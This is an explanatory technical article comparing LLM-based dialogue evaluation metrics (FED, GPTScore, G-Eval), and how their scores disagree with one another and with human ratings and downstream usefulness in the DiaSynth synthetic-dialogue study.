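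Examples have a less consistent effect. For translations, 12 examples raised text-davinci-001's correlation for overall quality from 32.6 to 39.1. For text-ada-001, the smallest GPT-3 model, the correlation for accuracy fell from 23.7 to 22.5 with one example and to 21.5 with two, but reached 29.5 with 12. Fu and colleagues suggest that a single example gives a small model a one-sided picture. For descriptions of San Francisco restaurants, examples lowered the average correlation for informativeness from 24.7 to 24.0. Fu and colleagues also found that the choice of examples mattered a lot.

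The 19 scoring models come from four groups:

| Group | Developer | Number of models | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 5 | 350 million to 175 billion |
| OPT | Meta | 5 | 350 million to 66 billion |
| Flan-T5 | Google | 5 | 80 million to 11 billion |
| GPT-2 and GPT-J | OpenAI and EleutherAI | 4 | 355 million to 6 billion |

For dialogue, Fu and colleagues used only the five GPT-3 models, because this saved computation and those models had done well on the other tasks. They report one correlation for each model on each criterion, so their dialogue results do not show the effect of adding an instruction or examples.

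### Combining several criteria in one question

Fu and colleagues also tested whether a longer definition works better. Using text-curie-001 as the scoring model, they took the turn-level criterion "interesting" from the FED dataset and added other criteria to the question one at a time, starting with the one whose human ratings were closest to those for "interesting". With three criteria, for example, the question was "Is this an interesting response that is specific and engaging?" They always compared the scores with the human ratings for "interesting" alone.

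In the main text, the correlation rises from 30.8 with "interesting" alone to 48.6 with two more criteria, and to 51.4 with five in all. The paper's appendix gives slightly different figures:

| Criteria in the question | Criterion added | Human correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Interesting | 36.9 |
| 2 | Engaging | 40.7 |
| 3 | Specific | 48.6 |
| 4 | Correct | 50.0 |
| 5 | Relevant | 51.3 |
| 6 | Understandable | 50.9 |
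| 7 | Semantically appropriate | 51.4 |
| 8 | Fluent | 50.3 |

Here 51.4 is the result with seven criteria, and five give 51.3, a negligible difference. The starting figure matters more. The 30.8 in the main text is also text-curie-001's result in the main dialogue experiment, where the prompt uses a different question about whether the AI's responses are interesting. If the figure comes from that experiment, about 6 of the 20.6 points gained come from rewording the question, not from adding criteria.

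The improvement is clear either way, and most of it comes with "engaging" and "specific". The differences among the last five rows are probably noise, because Fu and colleagues drew 100 samples from each dialogue dataset, and at that sample size a correlation of 50 has a standard error of about 8.

The GPTScore paper points out that, with the longer question, a model with 6.7 billion parameters overtakes text-davinci-001, which has 175 billion and reached 50.1. However, the larger model had only the short definition, so the comparison does not show that a good definition makes up for size.

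It is also unclear why the longer question helps. Its wording may be a better description of what people mean by "interesting". Or people who like a response may also rate it highly on everything else, so that a question about several virtues captures their general liking. In that case, combining the definitions would make separate scores for coherence, diversity and consistency harder to tell apart.

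### What the dialogue prompts score

For dialogue, GPTScore does not work in the way described so far. In the appendix on prompt design, Fu and colleagues explain that they turned dialogue evaluation into answering a yes/no question. The prompt for a whole-dialogue criterion has these parts, in order:

1. an instruction to answer a question about a conversation between a human and an AI
2. the question, followed by the options "(a) Yes." and "(b) No."
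3. the conversation
4. the words "Answer: Yes."

The diversity question is "Is there diversity in the AI responses?" The consistency question is whether the AI gives consistent information throughout the conversation. The coherence question is more specific than the definition of coherence in the paper's main text because it includes the phrase "a good conversation flow", which was also in the question for FED's human raters.

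The conversation comes before the answer, so its tokens serve as context and don't count towards the score. The only text scored is "Yes.", which most models split into one token for the word and another for the full stop. The full stop should make little difference to the ranking, since it is almost certain to follow "Yes" when the option already appears that way in the prompt. The score is therefore, in effect, the log-probability of "Yes".

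This is yes-probability scoring, and it measures something different from the likelihood of a text:

| | Likelihood of the text | Yes-probability scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Write a text with this quality | Answer whether the dialogue has this quality |
| Tokens that count | Every token of the text | "Yes" and perhaps the full stop |
| Dividing by length | Can change the ranking | Leaves the ranking unchanged |
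| Use by Fu and colleagues | Summaries, translations, descriptions of data | Dialogues |

Dividing by length leaves the ranking unchanged because the scored answer is the same for every dialogue. The two methods can give the same text very different scores. An original joke may be very improbable as a reply and still make "Yes" a likely answer when the model is asked whether the reply is interesting. An exchange of standard greetings is probable but should make "Yes" a less likely answer to that question.

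Yes-probability scoring also avoids a problem with FED. For some criteria, FED uses only complaints, and most of the score for those criteria comes from how predictable the conversation is. Yes-probability scoring is closer to FULL, but it uses "Yes" instead of follow-up utterances.

The prompts for single responses have the same form but are harder to interpret. They have a slot for the conversation history but none for the response being evaluated. They also refer to the AI's "responses" in the plural, although FED's raters judged one response at a time. In the main text, Fu and colleagues describe these criteria as scoring a text given its source, which for summaries means the likelihood of the text. A reader could reasonably implement either method.

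The question for specificity is also badly worded. It asks whether the responses are "generic or specific to the conversation" but offers only yes and no as answers, so it is unclear whether a high score means specific or generic.

Users have to adapt the prompts for synthetic dialogue. If a model writes a conversation between a doctor and a patient, neither speaker is "the AI", so the user must either relabel one of them or rewrite the question to cover both. Some teams may instead compute the likelihood of the whole dialogue given an instruction to write a coherent one. This also fits the general formula, so readers can't know what a paper's GPTScore measures unless the paper includes its template.

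### Why a raw yes-probability can mislead

After "Answer:", a model spreads its probability over its whole vocabulary. Besides "Yes" and "No", likely continuations include "(a)", lowercase "yes", and the first word of a longer reply. The raw probability of "Yes" therefore depends on how likely the model is to answer yes rather than no, and on how likely it is to word that answer as "Yes".

One can separate the two by dividing the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No":

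normalised score = *p*(Yes) / (*p*(Yes) + *p*(No)).

The next example, with invented figures, has two dialogues for which the raw and normalised scores disagree.

| Dialogue | *p*(Yes) | *p*(No) | Log of *p*(Yes) | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.004 | 0.001 | -5.52 | 80% |
| B | 0.03 | 0.03 | -3.51 | 50% |

For dialogue A, "Yes" is four times as probable as "No", while for dialogue B the two are equally probable. The raw score still ranks B higher because "Yes" is 7.5 times as probable there as in A. GPTScore would also rank B first, since its formula has no term for "No". A difference like this in the probability of "Yes" could come from formatting alone. If dialogue A contained a quiz with lettered answers, the model might be more likely to continue with "(a)" instead of "Yes" or "No".

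Normalised scores are less reliable when both probabilities are small. For dialogue A, 99.5% of the probability goes to other tokens. If "(a)", meaning yes, has a probability of 0.60 and "(b)", meaning no, has 0.35, including them brings the totals to 0.604 for yes and 0.351 for no, and the normalised score drops from 80% to 63%. It is safer to add up the probabilities of all the common ways of saying yes and no, or to reword the prompt until most of the probability falls on the two words.

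Without calibration, a normalised score of 80% does not mean that 80% of human raters would say yes.

A GPTScore computed by the formula is a log-likelihood, so it cannot be positive. Yet the paper's overview diagram shows scores of 0.9 for relevance and 0.8 for informativeness. Anyone who publishes positive scores has changed the scale, perhaps by converting the logarithms back into probabilities or by reversing the sign. If the sign is reversed, a lower number is better.

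### Access to probabilities and withdrawn models

Computing the likelihood of a supplied text requires the probability of every token in it, so an interface that returns only the text the model generates is not enough. OpenAI's GPT-3 interface used to provide these probabilities. A user on the Hugging Face forum mentions in *How can I access prompt scores/logprobs?* that a setting called "echo" gave access to the log-probabilities of the prompt.

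All five GPT-3 models that Fu and colleagues used have since gone. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists them as shut down on 4 January 2024:

- text-ada-001
- text-babbage-001
- text-curie-001
- text-davinci-001
- text-davinci-003

Microsoft also hosted the models and set a later date, 14 June 2024, for existing customers, according to its *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models*. The conference that published the final version of the GPTScore paper opened two days later.

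OpenAI recommended gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct as a replacement for all five. It later scheduled that model to shut down on 28 September 2026, along with babbage-002 and davinci-002, the successors to its older base models. By November 2026, the three were no longer on OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns, which suggests they closed on schedule. A direct successor seems unlikely, because in 2023 OpenAI labelled the completions interface "legacy" and said it had no plans to publicly release new models for it.

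As a result, nobody can repeat the GPTScore experiments on dialogue with the original scoring models. The other 14 models have downloadable weights, but Fu and colleagues did not test them on dialogue. A similar model is not a safe substitute. Text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-003 are the same size, but their average correlations with human judgments of whole dialogues were 54.3 and 13.5.

Yes-probability scoring requires less access to the model than computing the likelihood of a text. The user can end the prompt at "Answer:", generate one token, and read the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". For the completions interface, OpenAI's *Create completion* describes a setting that returns log-probabilities for up to five of the most likely tokens at each output position, plus the chosen one. In the example above, the "Yes" with a probability of 0.004 might not be among these, and the user would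 know only that it was no more probable than the fifth token. Users in *Is `logprobs` being deprecated*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, report that the chat interface at first offered no log-probabilities but later gained them. A team choosing a hosted model therefore needs to know whether it returns log-probabilities and for how many tokens.

Both methods are possible with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, because the user can compute the probability of every token in any text. UK AISI's Inspect can do this only through vLLM, a program for running open-weight models, or through Amazon's SageMaker when it is running vLLM. Inspect can score a whole text or only the tokens at the end.

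According to its documentation, Inspect scores only the last token unless the user specifies how many tokens at the end to score. With a GPTScore prompt that ends in "Yes.", that token would usually be the full stop, so the score would have almost nothing to do with the quality of the dialogue. The documentation also recommends sending raw text without a chat template, because the template's hidden markers, which show a chat model who is speaking, distort the probabilities.

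Open weights also make published scores easier to reproduce. OpenAI plans to shut down the remaining versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, after which nobody will be able to recompute their scores through its API. A team that downloads its scoring model can keep the exact version it used, and others can rerun the scores if the team publishes its template and says whether it divided by length.

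## What the scores said about one synthetic dataset

In the DiaSynth study (*Findings* of NAACL 2025), Suresh and colleagues scored the same dialogues with FED, GPTScore and G-Eval and reported the results for every criterion. They then trained other models on the dialogues to see whether the dialogues were useful as training data. They report no human ratings, so the study can't show directly which metric is right, but readers can compare the three sets of scores with one another and with the training results.

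### How DiaSynth writes a dialogue

DiaSynth's 16 starting topics include remote work, pets, the stock market and food. The generator (the model that writes the dialogues) produces six subtopics for each topic and six personas for each subtopic. For a subtopic like medical diagnostics, the personas might include a doctor and a patient. The program checks for subtopics and personas that are too similar, then pairs up the personas. Six personas make 15 pairs, so 96 subtopics allow at most 1,440 dialogues. The datasets had 30 to 405 fewer than that.

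Before writing a dialogue, the generator has to reason about its setting in a chain-of-thought step. The prompt lists characteristics such as the speakers' ages, how well they know each other, their moods, where they are and whether they agree. The generator picks a value for each and explains how it will affect the conversation. The prompt also contains example dialogues from one of two existing collections, the fairly formal DialogSum or the casual SAMSum.

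Suresh and colleagues generated dialogues with GPT-4o and with compressed 8-bit versions of three open-weight models, Phi-3, InternLM-2.5 and LLaMA-3. They used two sets of examples with each of the four models, which produced eight datasets. They set the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, to only 0.2 for the dialogues, so the models mostly chose high-probability words.

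### G-Eval's probability-weighted rating

*G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) refines the prompted judge by having the model write its own list of evaluation steps from a description of the task and a definition of the criterion. The model then receives the description, definition and steps along with the text, and fills in a form with a numerical score.

They noticed two problems with using that number as the score. One rating often dominates, such as 3 on a scale of 1 to 5, and models usually give whole numbers even when asked for decimals, so many texts tie. G-Eval therefore uses the probability of every possible rating:

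score = Σ *p*(*s*ᵢ) × *s*ᵢ,

where the *s*ᵢ are the possible ratings and *p*(*s*ᵢ) is the probability that the model gives to each. Suppose that on a scale of 1 to 3 the model gives the ratings probabilities of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.80. The most likely rating is 3, but the score is 0.05 + 0.30 + 2.40 = 2.75.

GPT-4's token probabilities were not available at the time, so Liu and colleagues sampled 20 answers per text and estimated the probabilities from how often each rating appeared. On news summaries, weighting the ratings this way raised GPT-4's average correlation with human ratings only from 0.502 to 0.514. On Topical-Chat, a set of human-rated responses, G-Eval with GPT-4 reached a correlation of 0.605 for coherence.

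A G-Eval score, unlike a raw yes-probability, has a fixed range because the probabilities of the ratings add up to 1. Suresh and colleagues scored engagingness, naturalness, coherence and groundedness on a scale of 1 to 3. Of these, only coherence is also a criterion in FED and GPTScore.

### Three metrics on the same dialogues

The table gives the published averages for coherence, diversity and consistency. The first four rows cover dialogues written with DialogSum examples, and the last four cover dialogues written with SAMSum examples.

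| Generator | FED coherence | FED diversity | FED consistency | GPTScore coherence | GPTScore diversity | GPTScore consistency | G-Eval coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 (DialogSum) | 0.9536 | 0.9534 | 0.9540 | 0.0286 | 0.0310 | 0.0369 | 2.6308 |
| InternLM-2.5 (DialogSum) | 0.8439 | 0.8353 | 0.8359 | 0.0069 | 0.0196 | 0.0137 | 2.9990 |
| LLaMA-3 (DialogSum) | 0.9684 | 0.9596 | 0.9570 | 0.0189 | 0.0430 | 0.0321 | 2.9972 |
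| GPT-4o (DialogSum) | 0.9525 | 0.9423 | 0.9417 | 0.0039 | 0.0156 | 0.0080 | 3.0000 |
| Phi-3 (SAMSum) | 0.9161 | 0.9161 | 0.9199 | 0.0325 | 0.0372 | 0.0415 | 2.5848 |
| InternLM-2.5 (SAMSum) | 0.8746 | 0.8655 | 0.8734 | 0.0128 | 0.0408 | 0.0306 | 2.9983 |
| LLaMA-3 (SAMSum) | 0.9829 | 0.9712 | 0.9757 | 0.0288 | 0.0655 | 0.0612 | 2.9969 |
| GPT-4o (SAMSum) | 0.9939 | 0.9836 | 0.9878 | 0.0055 | 0.0162 | 0.0119 | 2.9982 |

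Suresh and colleagues conclude that LLaMA-3 "clearly dominates" on GPTScore and find it surprising that GPT-4o comes last. They suggest that GPT-4o's training may have made it more constrained, and that open models are better for generating human-like dialogue. They cite LLaMA-3's FED scores for diversity and depth, but LLaMA-3 beats GPT-4o on both only with DialogSum examples, and GPT-4o is ahead on both with SAMSum examples. They also cite GPTScore for likeability, where GPT-4o comes last in both halves of the study, but GPT-4o comes first in both on FED's likeability score.

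Their explanation of how the examples affect GPT-4o has a similar problem. In their table, GPT-4o scores higher with SAMSum than with DialogSum on eight of the ten criteria, and it moves from third place to first for coherence. Yet they write that GPT-4o does better on FED with DialogSum because the model suits formal dialogue, and worse with SAMSum because it adapts poorly to casual conversation.

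The abstract's claim that quality improves with model size, from 3 to 8 billion parameters, also depends on the metric. FED and G-Eval score LLaMA-3 higher than Phi-3 on coherence, but GPTScore scores Phi-3 higher. In any case, the generators come from different developers and differ in much more than size.

### How far the rankings agree

The rank correlation formula for human ratings can also be used to compare two metrics. The table shows how well the two metrics agree on which generators write the most coherent dialogues.

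| Pair of metrics | DialogSum examples | SAMSum examples |
|---|---|---|
| FED and GPTScore | 0.6 | -0.4 |
| FED and G-Eval | -0.6 | -0.2 |
| GPTScore and G-Eval | -1.0 | -0.8 |

Five of the six correlations are negative. With DialogSum examples, GPTScore's order is exactly the reverse of G-Eval's, and a team choosing a generator for coherence would pick Phi-3 with GPTScore, GPT-4o with G-Eval and LLaMA-3 with FED. On diversity and consistency, FED and GPTScore correlate positively with DialogSum examples (0.8 and 0.6) but negatively with SAMSum examples (-0.4 and -0.2).

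However, four generators are too few for a precise estimate. Four items have only 24 possible orders, so even a perfect reversal has a 1 in 24 chance of happening at random. Tiny score differences can also change the correlation a lot. With SAMSum examples, InternLM-2.5 leads GPT-4o on G-Eval by 0.0001, and if the two swapped ranks, the correlation between FED and G-Eval would go from -0.2 to 0.4.

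G-Eval barely separates the top three generators. InternLM-2.5's average of 2.9990 over 1,035 dialogues would result from one dialogue getting a 2 and the rest getting a 3. LLaMA-3's 2.9972 would take about three dialogues getting a 2. G-Eval and GPTScore differ most clearly on Phi-3, which is well behind the others on G-Eval in both halves but ranks first for coherence on GPTScore in both.

Suresh and colleagues also tested for hallucinations (false or repeated content), and the results add to the doubts about GPTScore's ranking. They used ChainPoll, which repeatedly asks a model to reason about whether a text contains any hallucinations. GPT-4o had the best ChainPoll score in both halves and LLaMA-3 the worst. On GPTScore's consistency criterion, GPT-4o came last in both halves, while LLaMA-3 came second in one and first in the other. Hallucination and inconsistency are different faults,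 so these results don't contradict each other, but the ChainPoll scores don't support the idea that GPT-4o wrote the worst dialogues.

### Whether a FED score of 0.95 is almost perfect

FED, as Mehri and Eskenazi define it, has no maximum score, but Suresh and colleagues describe the FED scores of LLaMA-3 and GPT-4o as "almost a perfect score (+1)" on most criteria.

The pattern across criteria suggests a different reading:

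| Dialogue-level criterion | Praise among the follow-ups | Range over the eight datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | No | 0.844 to 0.994 |
| Error recovery | No | 0.831 to 0.988 |
| Consistency | No | 0.836 to 0.988 |
| Diversity | No | 0.835 to 0.984 |
| Depth | No | 0.835 to 0.982 |
| Understanding | No | 0.828 to 0.979 |
| Likeability | Yes | -0.001 to 0.012 |
| Flexibility | Yes | -0.006 to 0.000 |
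| Informativeness | Yes | 0.001 to 0.014 |
| Inquisitiveness | Yes | -0.004 to 0.014 |

The six criteria with high scores are exactly the six whose follow-ups are all complaints. If the follow-ups did not affect the scores, the chance of this match would be 1 in 210.

This would be expected if the published FED scores are mean token losses, because the dialogue's own loss nearly cancels only when there are positive follow-up comments whose loss can be subtracted. On this reading, a score of 0.95 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.6, and a higher score means less predictable text, not a better dialogue. Scores near zero also don't mean that the dialogues are unlikeable or uninformative.

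Two details support this reading. First, the six high scores never differ by more than 0.024 within a dataset, whereas the generators' coherence scores differ by about 0.12. Such close scores would be very unlikely from separate measurements of six qualities, but we would expect them from six averages over mostly the same text. Second, understanding has the lowest of the six scores in all eight datasets, which could easily happen if its complaints are a little shorter or more predictable than the others.

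The program probably averaged the losses for the follow-ups instead of adding them up. Coherence has three complaints and consistency has two, so adding would make coherence scores about 1.5 times as high as consistency scores, but the two are almost equal.

All of this is inference, because Suresh and colleagues don't describe their FED calculation in enough detail to confirm it. Neither their paper nor the README for their code names the scoring model for any of the three metrics. The dataset's FED scores are low enough that the model may not have been DialoGPT, since FED averages on the human–chatbot conversations of ConvAI2 ran from 2.97 to 3.71. But text generated at a temperature of 0.2 is likely to be unusually predictable, which could also explain the low scores.

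If the reading is right, the scores near zero may be more informative, because they depend on whether praise or complaints are more likely. GPT-4o's DialogSum dialogues average about 240 tokens, so if the follow-ups were equally long, its likeability score of 0.0121 would correspond to a difference of about 3 in log-likelihood, making praise roughly 20 times as probable as a complaint. The same calculation for LLaMA-3's 0.0032 makes praise only about twice as probable. These figures are rough because the likeability follow-ups vary in length, but Suresh and colleagues may be right that GPT-4o has a real advantage on likeability.

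Teams that add their own criteria to FED can have the same problem. *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* adds a "robotic" criterion with two complaints, "You are robot." and "You do not sound like a person.", and no praise, so its FED score would also depend mainly on how predictable the conversation is.

### What yes-probabilities below 0.07 can show

Suresh and colleagues describe GPTScore as based on the probability of affirmative responses, so they evidently used yes-probability scoring. Their scores are positive, so the scores are most likely probabilities rather than log-probabilities, averaged over each dataset.

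The highest of the 80 published values is 0.0655, for the diversity of LLaMA-3's dialogues with SAMSum examples. If this is an average probability, at least 93% of the probability went to something other than the scored answer. This doesn't show that the dialogues were rated as bad, because "No" may have received even less probability. Suresh and colleagues don't report the probability of "No", so readers can't normalise the scores or tell which answer was more probable.

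Very different distributions can also have the same average. Phi-3's coherence score of 0.0286 with DialogSum examples could mean that all 1,215 dialogues had a yes-probability of about 3%, or that about 35 had a probability of 1 and the rest had 0.

Comparisons between generators are safer, provided that Suresh and colleagues used the same prompt and scoring model throughout. With DialogSum examples, the average probability of the scored answer was 4.8 times as high for LLaMA-3's coherence as for GPT-4o's. LLaMA-3's dialogues may be more coherent, or something about GPT-4o's dialogues may make the scoring model word its answer differently. The second explanation fits the results well, because GPT-4o comes last on all ten criteria in both halves of the study. GPT-4o is unlikely to be worse than the other three at coherence, diversity, likeability and everything else, especially since G-Eval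 gives it nearly perfect ratings. A single cause that lowers the probability of "Yes" for every question would produce the same result.

Comparisons between criteria are less reliable. In every dataset the diversity score is higher than the coherence score, sometimes four times as high. But the two questions are worded differently, and that alone may change how likely the model is to answer "Yes", so the gap does not establish that the dialogues are more diverse than they are coherent.

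### Removing parts of the pipeline

To test whether the chain-of-thought step helps, Suresh and colleagues had Phi-3 write dialogues on eight topics with and without it. Here are the results with SAMSum examples:

| Criterion | FED without | FED with | GPTScore without | GPTScore with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.9667 | 0.9125 | 0.0076 | 0.0324 |
| Diversity | 0.9586 | 0.9124 | 0.0172 | 0.0372 |
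| Consistency | 0.9621 | 0.9163 | 0.0149 | 0.0415 |

Adding the chain-of-thought step lowered FED's scores and raised GPTScore's on all ten criteria, and the GPTScore for coherence more than quadrupled. A team relying on only one metric would have kept the step with GPTScore and removed it with FED. With DialogSum examples, GPTScore again rose on every criterion, while FED's coherence score barely changed (0.9507 to 0.9521).

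Suresh and colleagues conclude that chain of thought tends to improve the dialogues. They suggest that FED's scores may have fallen because the dialogues became longer, but say this needs further research. The explanation is plausible if the scores are mean token losses, because a longer dialogue could then score lower without being worse. For example, if a dialogue has a loss of 0.85 per token and a 10-token complaint after it has a loss of 3.0 per token, the combined average is 1.05 for a 100-token dialogue and 0.95 for a 200-token one, because the improbable complaint makes up less of the longer text. Later turns are also often easier to predict, since the model has more context.

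The paper doesn't give the length of the dialogues written without chain of thought, so the effect of length on their scores can't be tested directly. Across the eight main datasets, length explains only some of the differences in scores. InternLM-2.5 wrote the longest dialogues in both halves, about 258 and 266 tokens (average turns multiplied by average tokens per turn), and has the lowest FED scores. But with SAMSum examples, Phi-3 wrote the shortest dialogues, about 195 tokens, and ranks only third for coherence.

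In another experiment with Phi-3, Suresh and colleagues removed either the subtopics or the personas. They report that the full pipeline had the highest coherence, diversity and consistency. With DialogSum examples, the GPTScore results match this claim, but FED's coherence score was highest without personas (0.9584, compared with 0.9536 for the full pipeline).

The results with SAMSum examples are unreliable because of an error in the paper. One table is captioned as FED scores and the next as GPTScore, but both contain the same 30 numbers. The published conference version has the same error. The values run from 0.0075 to 0.0415, which is the range of GPTScore in this study, so the FED results are probably missing. Suresh and colleagues write that removing personas gave the best results with SAMSum in the FED table. The printed numbers don't support this, so they may be referring to the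 missing results.

Even if these numbers are GPTScore values, some don't match the main results for the same generator. For example, the full pipeline's flexibility score is 0.0395 in these tables but 0.0260 in the main table, which lists 0.0395 as the inquisitiveness score. The table of GPTScore results with DialogSum examples has similar mismatches, such as an understanding score of 0.0363 instead of 0.0193. Someone may have copied values into the wrong rows.

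### Whether the scores predicted usefulness

Synthetic dialogues are meant to be training data, so another way to judge them is to test models trained on them. Suresh and colleagues trained four small models, DistilBART, BART, T5 and LED, to summarise dialogues. For the training data, each generator summarised its own dialogues. The researchers then tested the models on human dialogues from DialogSum and SAMSum and compared them with models trained on equal amounts of human data from those collections.

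The evaluation used three measures of summary quality. ROUGE-L counts the words that appear in the same order in both the summary and a reference summary. BERTScore compares the meaning of the two summaries using a language model's internal representations. QAGS generates questions about the summary and checks whether the dialogue gives the same answers.

Using LLaMA-3's dialogues, the models achieved on average 90.48% of the scores of models trained on human data, or 77.07% without QAGS. The published results give these averages for each measure:

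| Measure | Score relative to training on human data |
|---|---|
| QAGS | 117% |
| BERTScore | 87% |
| ROUGE-L | 67% |

QAGS raises the overall figure, but it is a poor measure here. Suresh and colleagues found that some untrained models got high QAGS scores by copying sentences from the dialogue instead of summarising it. LED's QAGS score on DialogSum was 0.826 before any training and 0.487 after training on human data, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a better summary.

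Even 77% overstates the synthetic data's contribution, because it includes what the models could do before training. BART's BERTScore on DialogSum, for example, was 0.527 before training, 0.603 after training on LLaMA-3's dialogues and 0.687 after training on human data. The synthetic data therefore produced 48% of the improvement that the human data did. The average over the four models and both collections is about 52% for BERTScore and 25% for ROUGE-L. The abstract reports an average improvement of 16.47% over the untrained models, but the 24 published results average about 12%.

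Part of the shortfall may come from the summaries rather than the dialogues. Suresh and colleagues point out that the models were trained on machine-written summaries but tested against human-written ones, which may have had a different format.

One way to check whether any metric predicted usefulness is to rank the generators by the average result of the four summarising models and compare that ranking with the generators' coherence scores. The comparison excludes QAGS because of the copying problem.

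| Test | FED | GPTScore | G-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DialogSum, BERTScore | 0.0 | -0.8 | 0.8 |
| DialogSum, ROUGE-L | 0.4 | 0.4 | -0.4 |
| SAMSum, BERTScore | 0.8 | -0.8 | 0.4 |
| SAMSum, ROUGE-L | 0.4 | 0.6 | -0.8 |

GPTScore and G-Eval each correlate positively with one measure of summary quality and negatively with the other. FED does best, with no negative correlations, but the evidence is weak because there are only four generators and they differ little in usefulness. With DialogSum, the generators' average BERTScores range from 0.595 to 0.623, compared with 0.698 for human data. If FED's coherence score actually measures unpredictability, its modest success might mean that less predictable dialogues make better training data, not that FED detects coherence.

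Suresh and colleagues also trained T5 and BART to write replies, using dialogues from LLaMA-3 and GPT-4o. The synthetic data did much better on this task, improving BERTScore by 79% to 91% as much as human data did. LLaMA-3's dialogues were slightly better for BART (0.672 against 0.663) and GPT-4o's were slightly better for T5 (0.661 against 0.657), although the GPTScore coherence scores were about five times as high for LLaMA-3's dialogues.

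## Agreement with human ratings on the FED dataset

The DiaSynth study had no human ratings to compare its scores with, but researchers have tested both metrics on the FED dataset, which includes them. The FED metric's scores agree moderately well with the human ratings on diversity and topic depth, weakly on coherence and hardly at all on consistency. GPTScore's results depend mostly on the scoring model. With one version of GPT-3, its scores agree with human ratings better than FED's on every dialogue-level criterion, but with a later version of the same size, they do worse than FED's on most of them.

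### FED's results by criterion

Mehri and Eskenazi report a correlation for each criterion and each of the four versions of DialoGPT they tried. Here is a selection:

| Criterion | 345M, from scratch | 345M, from GPT-2 | 762M, from scratch | 762M, from GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.195 | 0.151 | 0.149 | 0.251 |
| Diversity | 0.449 | 0.431 | 0.414 | 0.420 |
| Consistency | 0.041 | 0.011 | 0.006 | 0.116 |
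| Topic depth | 0.522 | 0.479 | 0.470 | 0.476 |
| Overall, dialogue level | 0.401 | 0.359 | 0.355 | 0.443 |
| Overall, turn level | 0.122 | 0.092 | 0.094 | 0.209 |

The version in the last column has the best overall results, but Mehri and Eskenazi adjusted the follow-up utterances on that version, which may have helped it. The choice of version makes little difference to the results for diversity and depth, but the other three versions score 0.06 to 0.11 lower for coherence and consistency.

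With 124 conversations, a correlation has to be above about 0.18 to differ reliably from zero. None of the four versions reaches this threshold for consistency. The best version is also below it for error recovery (0.165) and inquisitiveness (0.163).

Mehri and Eskenazi attribute the poor result for consistency to DialoGPT's training on Reddit, where people rarely react to contradictions. They add that a better model could overcome this by composing remarks it had never seen, as people do. DialoGPT seems able to do so for some complaints, such as "You really don't know much", but not for complaints about rarer subjects like consistency.

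*DynaEval* (2021), which introduced a competing metric, suggests that FED does well on diversity and depth because its underlying model, DialoGPT, was trained on Reddit, which covers many topics and ways of expressing things.

A less flattering explanation is that FED's scores for coherence, consistency, diversity and depth are nearly identical. All four use only complaints, so they mostly measure how unpredictable the conversation is to DialoGPT. In that case, the correlations differ mainly because the human ratings differ. The raters scored human speakers much higher than the Meena chatbot for diversity (2.88 against 2.46) and depth (2.78 against 2.28), but only slightly higher for coherence (2.94 against 2.88). A score that only separated human conversations from chatbot ones would therefore match the ratings for diversity and depth better than those for coherence. Correlating FED's coherence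 scores with the human ratings for depth would be one way to check this explanation.

### Two trained metrics on the same conversations

DynaEval requires training, though not on human ratings. It learns to score each human conversation above a damaged copy of it, made, for example, by replacing one remark with a remark from another conversation.

*SelF-Eval* (Ma, Zhuang and colleagues, 2022) extended this idea by varying the number of replaced turns from zero to the number of rounds in the conversation (a round is one turn by each speaker). Its model learns to give lower scores to conversations with more replacements. For example, the target score for a conversation of eight rounds with two replacements is 0.75.

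Both metrics give a conversation a single score, which the researchers compared with the human ratings for every criterion:

| Criterion | FED (762M, from GPT-2) | DynaEval | SelF-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.251 | 0.423 | 0.436 |
| Diversity | 0.420 | 0.332 | 0.263 |
| Consistency | 0.116 | 0.352 | 0.347 |
| Topic depth | 0.476 | 0.439 | 0.327 |
| Overall, dialogue level | 0.443 | 0.482 | 0.435 |
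| Overall, turn level | 0.209 | 0.264 | 0.292 |

The general-purpose scores match people's ratings for coherence and consistency much better than the FED scores designed for those criteria. This is a reason not to use FED to report separate qualities. It also suggests that the raters' answers about consistency partly reflect whether the conversation made sense overall, because neither DynaEval nor SelF-Eval was trained specifically on contradictions.

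*DynaEval* and Ma et al. both point out that FED is strong where their own metrics are weak, and Ma et al. propose combining FED with theirs.

Both papers also test a simpler metric, which uses GPT-2 to compute how likely each response is given the conversation so far. Its correlation with overall ratings was about 0.12 for whole conversations and -0.09 for single responses. So the probability of a response, with no follow-up or question about quality, is a very poor predictor of how much people will like it.

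### GPTScore with five GPT-3 models

To save money, Fu and colleagues tested GPTScore on random samples of 100 from each level of the FED dataset. The table gives the correlations on the ordinary scale from -1 to 1:

| Criterion | text-ada-001 | text-babbage-001 | text-curie-001 | text-davinci-001 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.187 | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.569 | 0.134 |
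| Diversity | 0.149 | 0.052 | 0.215 | 0.628 | -0.066 |
| Consistency | 0.337 | 0.099 | 0.184 | 0.329 | 0.181 |
| Topic depth | 0.090 | 0.129 | 0.282 | 0.669 | 0.341 |
| Average of ten dialogue-level criteria | 0.253 | 0.213 | 0.286 | 0.543 | 0.135 |
| Average of eight turn-level criteria | 0.161 | 0.099 | 0.254 | 0.383 | 0.328 |

Text-davinci-001 has by far the best results at the dialogue level. It beats the original FED figures on all ten criteria and the original DynaEval figures on all but consistency, where DynaEval has 0.352. Consistency is also text-davinci-001's worst criterion, and text-ada-001 does just as well on it with 350 million parameters instead of 175 billion.

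The averages in the last two rows are not comparable with the "overall" correlations for FED and DynaEval. An overall correlation measures how closely one score tracks people's overall impression, a criterion Fu and colleagues do not include. The comparable average, over the ten dialogue-level criteria, is 0.274 for FED and 0.379 for DynaEval.

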